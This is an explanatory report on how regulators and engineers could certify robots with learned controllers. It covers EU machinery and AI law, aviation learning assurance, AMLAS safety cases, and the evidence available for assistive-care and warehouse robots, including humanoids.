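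Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, conclude in their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that a fully trained system that no longer develops falls outside the rule. The Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie reads the recital the same way in *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026). Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the rule does cover such systems, because the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, whether or not training continues. It explicitly includes frozen networks trained by reinforcement learning. Gorenflos López points out that many gradations lie between the recital's two extremes. Both definite answers suit the interests of those who give them, since manufacturers would like to avoid outside examinations and Intertek sells AI assurance.

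The wording fits the narrow reading better, because "self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes by itself, and the rules on risk assessment refer to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. But the stated reasons support the broad reading, since freezing a network makes it no less opaque or dependent on its training data.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that could help, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

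Manufacturers may gain less from the narrow reading than it appears. The regulation separately lists logic units for safety functions and protective devices that detect people, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers can approve these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. A company that sells a camera with a learned person detector would struggle to find such standards, so it might need a notified body even if its network counts as frozen.

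A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so monthly retraining announced in advance doesn't qualify. Under the recitals, manufacturers should instead consider foreseen updates in the original risk assessment, which means assessing networks that don't exist yet. A manufacturer can do this convincingly only if something outside the network limits the harm that any version could cause.

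### The AI Act's revised timetable

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of rules for machinery. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which removed machinery from the full high-risk regime and postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. The German commission for occupational safety and standardisation (KAN) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery was contentious for a long time and that lawmakers introduced it at short notice.

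The AI requirements will move into the Machinery Regulation instead. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new provisions, under which the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules and apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

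Machines sold between January 2027 and August 2028 could therefore meet the Machinery Regulation before the new AI requirements exist. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The question of frozen networks also affects whether the AI Act classes a controller as high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product also requires an outside assessment. Under the Act, a safety component can be any component whose failure endangers people, which would include the controller that keeps a 90 kg humanoid upright. But the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only for listed categories. If a humanoid contains nothing on the list, its balance controller isn't high-risk, even if a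 fall could seriously injure someone.

### How aviation treats learned systems

Aviation regulators set stricter limits, typically less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and have spent longer considering what could replace tracing requirements to code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which traces requirements to data and tests instead. In guidance from 2024, EASA asks developers to define the operating domain, show that the training data cover it, document and check the training process, and test the finished model on separate data. It also asks them to verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs.

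EASA's guidance starts with AI that assists a human or works alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA began a consultation on turning this approach into formal rules.

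The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, and confined its first version to supervised learning with models frozen before use. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes a similar distinction between "learned" systems, which no longer change, and "learning" systems, which do. These aviation bodies thus treat freezing as a condition that makes assurance possible. Under the narrow reading of the Machinery Regulation, freezing would instead exempt a system from the outside examination.

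A robotics company could borrow most of this process, but not the part about data. An inspector can check a supervised network's fixed set of training examples for gaps, but reinforcement learning has no such set, so the inspector has to examine the simulator, the reward function and the record of visited states instead.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

Where no standard lists exactly what to do, a manufacturer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim such as "the robot doesn't injure workers in this warehouse", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A good safety case also states its assumptions and addresses evidence against the claim. The evidence can be a proof, a test or a calculation, so the format suits learned components.

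AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. Suppose a network finds workers in camera images so that the braking program can stop the robot, which drives at up to 1.5 m/s. AMLAS has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the robot and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the network has to meet. Here, it must report every worker early enough for the robot to stop.
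2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable terms. The robot needs 2.25 m to stop. If detection takes 0.2 s, it travels another 0.3 m, and if the reported position can be wrong by 0.1 m, the network has to detect every worker by 2.65 m. It must do so in dim light and when the worker is kneeling.
3. **Data.** They collect images that are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced, and keep separate sets for training, for testing during development, and for final verification.
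4. **Training.** They choose a type of network, train it, and record the reasons for their choices and the test results.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers check the network against the requirements, using data the developers have not seen and formal methods where possible.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the robot, test the whole system, and plan how to detect errors during operation and respond to them.

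At each stage, the engineers write down an argument that the evidence supports the claim, and they return to an earlier stage if it doesn't.

This helps a certifier find gaps in the evidence but doesn't fill them. Suppose the network detects the worker in all 10,000 verification images, each representing one encounter. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is then 0.03%. If the robot encounters ten workers an hour, this bound allows up to 0.003 misses per hour, which is 3,000 times the limit for performance level d. The engineers would have to show that another sensor catches the misses, or make a weaker safety claim.

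The York researchers designed AMLAS for supervised learning and have since adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. A safety case for a learned controller also needs an argument that the simulator resembles the real world closely enough for results in simulation to count as evidence about the real world.

### Keeping the network outside the safety function

Manufacturers usually avoid most of these difficulties by giving the learned controller no safety function. A laser scanner and a certified safety controller monitor the area around the robot and cut or limit motor power when someone comes too close. The network controls the robot's normal operation, and the manufacturer certifies the protective system by conventional methods.

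The law supports this division between the learned controller and the certified scanner. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is one the machine can function without. A robot can't function without its controller, so the controller isn't a safety component in this sense. If the controller also has no protective role, the rule on self-evolving safety systems doesn't apply to it. The manufacturer can also retrain the controller without recertifying the scanner.

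Retraining can still change the accident rate. Suppose the protective system misses one dangerous approach in 10,000, perhaps because the person is in an unusual posture. If the network makes such an approach once every 100 hours, driving the robot at someone without slowing, the robot will hit a person about once in a million hours. If a retrained network makes one every hour, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, even though the protective system is unchanged. This is why TR 5469 has a separate usage level for AI that affects a safety function indirectly.

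The method stops working when cutting the power is itself dangerous, as with a walking humanoid that could fall onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Keeping the robot balanced is then part of keeping people safe, so a network that does the balancing is again part of the safety function.

A scanner that stops the robot near anyone won't work when the robot has to touch people, for example to help a patient out of bed. It also doesn't address hazards unrelated to distance, such as a box that slips from the gripper above a worker's foot. The more a robot has to do close to people, the more its safety depends on how its controller behaves.

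### Proof, understanding or a record of safe use

Where safety depends on the network, experts disagree about what should count as enough evidence. Some would approve a controller only if its makers can explain it or prove it safe. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), an article published by KAN, argues that manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of their products. It points out that designers of neural networks often can't explain satisfactorily, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did. That makes it hard to rely on a network to keep people away from moving parts. Rudin's argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions leads to a similar demand.

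Supporters of statistical evidence reply that employers trust a forklift driver on the basis of a test and a record of safe driving, without examining how the driver's brain produces decisions. They add that a proof covers only a model of the robot, whereas a record covers the robot itself, including hazards nobody thought of. Standards already accept such records to some extent. The "proven in use" route in IEC 61508, for example, lets a manufacturer rely on documented experience with the same component in similar conditions.

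The comparison between learned controllers and human drivers has limits. People have long experience of how other people behave in new situations, but much less with learned controllers. Robots that run identical networks also share every fault in them, whereas blind spots vary from driver to driver. A "proven in use" argument requires a component that stays the same, but many robotics companies continually retrain their controllers.

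Requiring proof of safety would currently exclude every controller that works from camera images, including some that might be safer than the people or machines they replace. Waymo's crash record is reasonable evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, even though nobody has proved their networks safe. A company can collect three million hours of experience only by exposing people to a robot whose failure rate it doesn't yet know, so the disagreement over requiring proof is partly about who bears that risk.

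A protective system reduces this problem because it turns many potential accidents into recorded stops, at much lower risk to workers. If a warehouse robot makes one dangerous approach per 100 hours, 3,000 hours of operation will produce about 30 stops. That is enough for a rough estimate of how often the network errs. The manufacturer can then combine this estimate with the protective system's certified failure rate, provided the manufacturer also checks for cases that both the network and the protective system would miss. No such arrangement exists yet for a humanoid whose network keeps it from falling onto a patient, because the dangerous failure is the fall itself.

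## Certifying learned controllers for assistive care and warehouses

A certified scanner that stops the robot when someone comes near can protect people even if nobody can verify the robot's controller, provided that stopping is safe and that people can work out of the robot's reach. Most warehouse robots meet both conditions. Robots that feed, dress or lift people have to touch them, and stopping partway through is often unsafe.

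### When contact is the task

The braking robot's specification was that it never touches the worker. A feeding robot has to put a fork into someone's mouth, so its specification must distinguish helpful contact from harmful contact, and writing that specification is the main difficulty in certifying robots for care.

Engineers can start with a limit on force. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and the user's face is 3 cm closer than the controller's estimate. The arm pushes with 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 N, about the weight of a 3 kg bag. Over 10 cm² of padding, the pressure is 0.03 N/mm². On four fork tips of 1 mm² each, it is 7.5 N/mm², 250 times as high. The limit therefore has to depend on the tool and on the part of the body it touches.

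The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It allows a sustained force of 140 N on the hand and 65 N on the face, though it advises against any contact with the face. The pressure limits come from tests in which researchers measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. Many people who need care have fragile skin or brittle bones, and some cannot feel pain in the limb the robot is holding.

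A warehouse worker can step back, shout or press the emergency stop, but a person with paralysis may be unable to do any of these. An assistive robot's controller therefore can't treat a lack of protest as a sign that nothing is wrong. A person with dementia may also pull away for reasons unrelated to the robot.

Stopping an assistive robot does not always make it safe. If a feeding arm locks with the fork between the user's teeth, a muscle spasm can drive the user's head onto the fork. A lifting robot that loses power drops its patient, and one that locks its joints leaves the patient hanging until somebody comes. The safe response is to withdraw the fork or lower the patient, and the robot needs a working controller to do either.

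### What trials with people have measured

Dressing provides some of the clearest tests of reinforcement learning on people. In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained several controllers in simulation to pull a sleeve up a person's arm, each for a different range of arm poses. The controllers received a point cloud, a set of positions in space measured by a depth camera. The researchers combined these controllers into one and tested it on 17 participants in 510 trials with different garments and poses. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm.

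That figure measures how well the robot dresses people and is weak evidence about rare injuries. Even if none of the 17 participants was harmed, the 95% upper bound on the share of users harmed in such a session would be 16%. The 510 trials do not lower this bound much, because the 30 or so trials on each person are not independent.

The same group addressed force in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Simulators are poor at predicting how hard a snagged sleeve pulls on an arm, so the researchers measured real forces and trained a second network to predict them. At each step, the robot looks for a movement that advances the sleeve and keeps the predicted force below a limit. In 240 trials with 10 participants, the method worked much better than earlier ones. It resembles a safety filter, but it gives no guarantee because the force predictions come from a trained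 network.

Feeding studies have involved more of the people who would use the robot. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) built an arm that places food inside the mouth of people who cannot lean forward. A learned classifier uses readings taken during contact to distinguish a spasm, a deliberate push of the tongue, an intentional bite and an accidental touch, and the arm responds differently to each. The system fed 13 care recipients with various conditions, who described it as comfortable and safe. Safety depends on the classifier because the arm should yield to a spasm but hold still during a bite.

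*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of a feeding robot outside the laboratory. Five users with motor impairments and one community researcher, a disabled person who had helped to develop the system, ate meals in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A community researcher then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. Unexpected situations kept arising, and the researchers concluded that users could overcome many of them if the system gave them enough control. This is good evidence for keeping the user in charge, but because the trials relied on users who could intervene, they do not show how safe the robot would be for someone unable to do so.

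An exoskeleton is in constant contact with its user. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-Free Exoskeleton Assistance via Learning in Simulation*, trained a hip exoskeleton's controller by reinforcement learning on a simulated human body with muscles. Able-bodied volunteers then used 24.3% less energy walking with the device, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs. These results do not apply to patients, because a badly timed push at the hip that a healthy person can usually correct with a step may cause someone recovering from a stroke to fall.

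These studies mainly report coverage, comfort and energy use. A certifier would also want a count of adverse events, meaning every injury, fall or other harm during a trial, whether or not the robot caused it. Clinical trials of drugs and medical devices routinely include one. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a trial had no injuries or nobody recorded them.

### Checking commands from brain signals

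Some people who cannot move could steer an assistive robot with brain signals. The robot then needs protection from misread intentions as well as from its own mistakes. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, describe a runtime check called GUARDIAN for this purpose. It works with EEG, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp:

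1. A network called a decoder reads the signals and assigns a probability to each of four commands. Imagining a movement of the left hand means "grasp", the right hand "release", the feet "move" and the tongue "rotate".
2. The monitor makes these probabilities less confident by mixing them with equal probabilities of 25%.
3. It checks whether the result is too uncertain, whether there is too much high-frequency noise in the signal, and whether the most likely command keeps changing.
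4. A planning program turns the command into a sequence of actions. The monitor checks that the objects are within reach, that the robot's configuration is safe and that each action can follow the last.
5. If any check fails, the robot holds still.

The monitor measures uncertainty by the normalised entropy

H = −(p₁·ln p₁ + p₂·ln p₂ + p₃·ln p₃ + p₄·ln p₄)/ln 4

which is 0 when one command is certain and 1 when all four are equally likely. Suppose the decoder gives "grasp" 70% and each of the others 10%. With the mixing used for the best decoder, these become 61% and 13%, so H is 0.79. The limit is 0.75, and the robot stays still. If the decoder had given "grasp" 80%, H would be 0.69 and the command would pass this check.

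Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on 5,184 recorded trials from nine people, with four decoders. In the final test, the decoders identified only 27% to 46% of the commands correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The monitor still correctly blocked a wrong command or allowed a correct one in 94% to 97% of trials. A monitor that relied only on the decoder's confidence did so in 71% to 78%.

GUARDIAN's high scores come largely from stopping the robot, which it did in 52% of trials with the best decoder and 71% with the worst. For the worst decoder, blocking every command would have scored 73%. In a separate test, the monitor was right in only 36.5% of cases with clean signals but 98.1% with added noise. The researchers attribute the increase to more frequent interventions as the signal got worse.

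The published figures also suggest that, with the best decoder, about 8% of the commands that reached the robot were wrong, or one in 13, if all the figures describe the same trials. Let x be the share of trials in which the monitor allowed a wrong command and y the share in which it blocked a correct one. The monitor decided wrongly in 5.8% of trials, so x + y = 5.8%. It allowed 47.7% of commands although only 46.0% were correct, so x − y = 1.7%. This gives x = 3.75%, which is about 8% of the 47.7% allowed. For the other three decoders, between 8% and 10% of the allowed commands were wrong.

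One wrong command in 13 might be tolerable for a robot that turns pages, but not for one holding hot tea over the user's lap. The experiment also involved no robot and no live user. Kim and Parker Jones point out that in a closed loop, a mistake can alarm the user, which disturbs the brain signals and makes the next command harder to read. They also acknowledge that frequent halts may frustrate users and reduce their independence.

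### Which rules apply to a care robot

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that help people outside industry. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of its replacement. The draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, bases requirements on the conditions of physical contact, and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered it for formal approval in July 2025, but it was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

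The new edition will not cover every use of robots in care. It excludes medical robots, and an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for transporting people. Unless the final text differs, a manufacturer whose robot moves patients from bed to chair would need other guidance on carrying them, the most dangerous part of the robot's job.

Whether medical-device law covers a robot depends on the use its manufacturer intends. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a medical device is a product intended for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or alleviating or compensating for an injury or disability. A robot arm sold to feed people who cannot use their hands would probably be a medical device because it compensates for a disability, but the same arm sold to fetch objects around the house is ordinary machinery. An exoskeleton that helps stroke patients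 walk is also a medical device, unlike one that helps warehouse workers lift boxes.

The manufacturer of a medical device has to evaluate clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after sale. A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical robots used for rehabilitation or to compensate for disabilities. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places powered leg exoskeletons in class II, its middle risk class, and requires clinical testing among other controls. The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI-based devices submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each change must pass. Such a plan suits learned controllers better than a new application after every round of training, but the manufacturer still has to test each version.

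China is considering stricter rules on consent. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news report, describes a planned mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, which companies are starting to use in elder care and child care. The standard would require a humanoid to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The industry ministry also proposed eight other mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. Requiring active confirmation is sensible, but it will be hardest to get from the people who most need help with washing and dressing, because many of them cannot easily speak or press a button. A brain-signal decoder that is right less than half of the time is too inaccurate to replace speech or a button.

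### What a certifier could obtain for a care robot

| Evidence available today | What would be missing |
|---|---|
| Forces and pressures on an instrumented dummy, measured for each tool and speed | Limits for frail skin, brittle bones and limbs without feeling |
| Certified limits on motor force and speed that do not depend on the network | Protection from harm below those limits, such as a fork in the wrong place or a twisted shoulder |
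| Supervised trials with the intended users, including a count of all adverse events | Enough people to bound rare injuries, and evidence about users who cannot object |
| Simulated tests on bodies of many sizes and poses | Proof that simulated cloth, skin and muscle push back as real ones do |
| Records of every halt and every intervention by a caregiver | Evidence of what would have happened if no caregiver had been there |

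A certifier could combine these to approve a feeding or dressing robot for a narrow group of users with a caregiver in the room. For a robot that lifts patients, the first two rows matter most, because dropping even one patient in a trial is unacceptable.

### Why most warehouse robots are easier

A warehouse operator can map the building, choose the flooring, train the staff and keep visitors out. People can stay behind a fence or a light curtain while the robots work. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, for example, drive in fenced areas, and staff who go in wear a vest that makes nearby robots slow down and avoid them. With such separation, a certifier can largely ignore the network and examine the fence, the scanner and the brakes instead.

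The standards for such machines are also further advanced, although there are several of them and they overlap.

| Standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots, mainly arms, and the work areas built around them | Published in two parts |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts | Published; second edition from 2023 |
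| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, including those with arms | Complete, with the third part published in 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots other than trucks and self-balancing robots | Working draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance actively | Committee draft in mid-2026 |

ISO 10218:2025 includes the contact limits formerly in ISO/TS 15066. ISO 3691-4 requires person detection at performance level d. R15.08 is an American standard for industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for manufacturers, installers and users. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes the part for users, which covers safe daily operation. That part matters for learned controllers because a user can invalidate the manufacturer's evidence by changing the floor or the loads. ISO's *Safety requirements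 for industrial mobile robots* would provide an international standard for mobile robots that are not trucks.

### Learned picking and routing

In most warehouses, the network decides which parcel to grasp or which way to send a robot, and other software limits the consequences. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Amazon's Robin arms, which pick parcels from piles. A network trained on production data estimates the probability that each possible grasp will succeed. The program ranks the grasps, then checks the most promising ones for collisions before the arm moves. If the network's estimate is wrong, the arm usually drops a parcel or fails to pick one up.

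*Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, reports that the fleet handled up to 6 million parcels a day and over 2 billion in total. Operation on this scale provides strong evidence about how often the arms drop parcels but much weaker evidence about injuries, because the arms have protected work areas and people are seldom close enough to be hurt.

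A picking robot can also decline a difficult job. According to BTW Media, Amazon's Vulcan Pick system succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to extract an item in one trial, but it completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received (71.5%), partly because its planning software deferred some of them. Declining is safe in a warehouse and causes little disruption, because a person can pick the remaining items later. A care robot that is partway through lowering a patient can't leave the rest of the job for someone to finish later.

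Routing software can affect thousands of robots at once. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* introduces DeepFleet, a family of models trained on millions of hours of warehouse data to predict mobile robot traffic. A wrong forecast should cause only a traffic jam, as long as each robot has its own obstacle detection and brakes. But a certifier would want to know whether the routing can send many more robots through places where people cross, since each pass is another chance for these protections to fail.

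Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes Amazon's newest model, FAR-1, which the company intends as a common basis for robots that navigate and handle objects. About 2 billion of its 62 billion parameters encode and decode images. The other 60 billion belong to a network divided into parts called experts, only some of which run for each input. FAR-1 recognises objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. Amazon says it can process a new camera image and produce a short response in under 200 milliseconds.

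In Amazon's tests, FAR-1 scored 58.1 at outlining objects named in words, compared with 54.1 for a specialised model from Meta. These scores measure average accuracy on images, but a certifier needs to know how often the model fails to detect a person and what stops the robot when it does. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s get about 0.6 m closer in 200 milliseconds. A certified scanner that reacts faster and does not depend on FAR-1 would be the natural protection. The certifier would also need to know what data the model was trained on, because gaps in the data could show which people and postures it is likely to miss.

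### How much experience fleets provide

Warehouses are the best place to collect operating evidence. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts 117,500 robots sold for transport and logistics in 2025. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 235 million hours in a year, far more than the 30 million needed to demonstrate performance level e. But the robots come from many manufacturers and run different software, so their hours cannot simply be added up.

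Ambi Robotics has much less operating experience. MHL News' *AI Foundation Model for Warehouse Robots* reports that the company trained its warehouse model, PRIME-1, on over 20 million images from 150,000 hours of sorting. If one fixed version had worked that long without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/150,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That falls within level a, the lowest. Level d would take twenty times as many hours. However, the images come from operation before PRIME-1 existed, so those hours provide no evidence about its own failures.

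Companies can also stop using a product before it has built up a safety record. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in October 2025. The following February, it announced that it no longer used the system but would continue to use the underlying technology (update to Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*). Any safety record Blue Jay had acquired would be only weak evidence that a different machine was safe.

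### What injury records show

Injury statistics compare warehouses with and without robots, not learned control with conventional control. Amazon told Fortune (2024) that injuries at its robotic warehouses were 8.5% lower in 2023 than at its other sites. One likely reason is better ergonomics. Amazon's Sequoia system presents goods between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, so workers crouch and stretch less.

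Other comparisons are less favourable. The investigative news organisation Reveal obtained Amazon's internal records in 2020 and found that serious injuries had been over 50% more common at robotic warehouses than at those without robots between 2016 and 2019. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that severe injuries fell by 40% at robotic Amazon warehouses, but less severe ones rose by 77%. Robots take over some heavy and dangerous work, while the remaining work becomes faster and more repetitive. Even a perfect proof about the robot's controller would not prevent injuries caused by the pace of work, such as a shoulder strained because items arrive faster.

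Robot-related deaths at work are rare and mostly involve older technology. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41. About 83% involved stationary robots, and in many cases a robot struck someone during maintenance. The usual precaution, whatever kind of controller the robot has, is to lock the power off before anyone enters the work area.

Individual incidents have a wide range of causes:

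- In December 2018, 24 workers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey went to hospital after an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent. No safety distance would have prevented this, because the gas spread through the building.
- In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of a warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado in London and started a fire. The collision was between machines, so a system that only detects people would not have stopped it.
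- In November 2023, an arm at a vegetable-sorting plant in South Korea crushed a technician who was inspecting its sensors. It had reportedly mistaken him for a box, which is an error that both learned and hand-written vision software can make.

None of these figures and cases isolates the effect of learned control. To do that, an incident report would have to record the software version, the network's command, and whether a safeguard or a remote operator had taken over. The EU will require manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. These data could help if they include the network's commands and investigators can obtain them.

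### When stopping makes the robot fall

The usual protective stop does not suit humanoids, which need active control just to stay standing, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine, and each has a drawback for a two-legged robot.

| Type of stop | What the machine does | Result for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
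| Category 0 | Cuts the power at once | It falls |
| Category 1 | Stops under power, then cuts it | It can kneel or sit down first, if its controller still works |
| Category 2 | Stops and keeps the power on | It stays upright only while its controller keeps it balanced |

A simple model shows how little time there is. Suppose a humanoid weighs 90 kg, has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, and loses power while leaning by a small angle θ₀. If it tips like a rigid pole with all its mass at that height, the angle after t seconds is roughly

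θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t·√(g/h))

where g is 9.8 m/s² and h is 0.9 m. From a lean of 1°, it reaches 30° after about 1.2 seconds. By the time it hits the floor, the fall has released about 800 joules, as much as a 10 kg box dropped from 8 m. A real humanoid's knees would buckle, so it might fall in a different direction and release the energy less abruptly, but a person standing next to it could still be badly hurt.

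The simplest protection is to keep people far enough from the robot. Suppose the robot is 1.8 m tall, needs two seconds to kneel and moves another metre while kneeling. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. To keep the person out of reach of a fall, the scanner has to trigger the stop when the person is 3.2 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 6.0 m away. Many warehouses can provide this much space around a fixed work area, and Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved containers in a separated area at a GXO warehouse. But companies buy humanoids partly because they fit into spaces built for people, and a six-metre zone in every direction removes much of that advantage.

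To work closer to people, the robot needs a kneeling controller that engineers can trust. They could add one as a simple fallback, but it would have to work in the middle of a step, on a slope, with a heavy box in the robot's hands, and when the robot is stopping because a knee motor has broken. Nobody has proved that a controller can do this on a full-size humanoid, which has several times as many state variables as the drone that is still difficult to analyze with reachability tools.

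Generative Bionics, an Italian company, combines a learned controller with separate safety-critical control and a skin that senses force, pressure and nearby objects. Its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". The company plans to run its first shipyard tests in early 2027 and launch commercially between 2028 and 2030, so the robot has no operating record yet. The skin could help the robot react sooner when it touches somebody, but it cannot stop the robot from falling once it has lost its balance.

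A humanoid robot can injure people with its arms even if it doesn't fall. In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations. A certifier can measure the force of such a blow directly by having the robot strike an instrumented dummy at full speed.

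### Standards for legged robots

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is the draft of ISO 25785-1, the first part of a planned series for robots that could become unstable without power. It covers robots with legs or balancing wheels in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes exoskeletons, robots steered entirely by a human operator, and all use outside industry. Europe began adopting it in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

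Manufacturers are already shipping humanoid robots, and the numbers are clearly growing fast. Robotics & Automation News cites a Counterpoint Research forecast of more than 50,000 shipments in 2026. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same sizes of robot. The federation says most uses are still specialised and often need people to operate the robots remotely. Hours under remote control are evidence about the motors and the operator, so a manufacturer should not count them towards the neural network's operating record.

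Le Fil Robotique describes a review of five ISO documents meant for humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published as of September 2026. It also points out that the applicable standard depends on what the robot does. A humanoid that carries boxes in a closed warehouse would come under ISO 25785-1, while the same machine helping customers in a shop would come under ISO 13482. A manufacturer moving from warehouses to shops therefore cannot simply reuse its safety case. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

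### What a certifier could obtain for a warehouse robot

| Evidence available today | What would be missing |
|---|---|
| Calculated failure rates for the scanner, safety controller and brakes | The rate at which the network drives the robot towards people, which can change with retraining |
| A site map with measured floor friction, slopes and crossing points | Assurance that the operator keeps the site that way |
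| Operating hours and protective stops, recorded for each software version | Enough hours with unchanged weights to reach level d without relying on the scanner |
| Tests with dropped loads, damaged packaging and blocked routes | Hazards that nobody has thought of, such as a punctured gas canister |
| For humanoids, measured falls and the size of the exclusion zone | A proven way to kneel from any position, and a published standard to certify against |

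For wheeled robots and fenced arms, the missing items mainly affect how often the robot stops and how many parcels it drops, so a certifier can treat the network as unpredictable and still approve the robot. The same is true of a humanoid behind a wide enough barrier. Without the barrier, the certifier would have to rely on the network that keeps the humanoid balanced.
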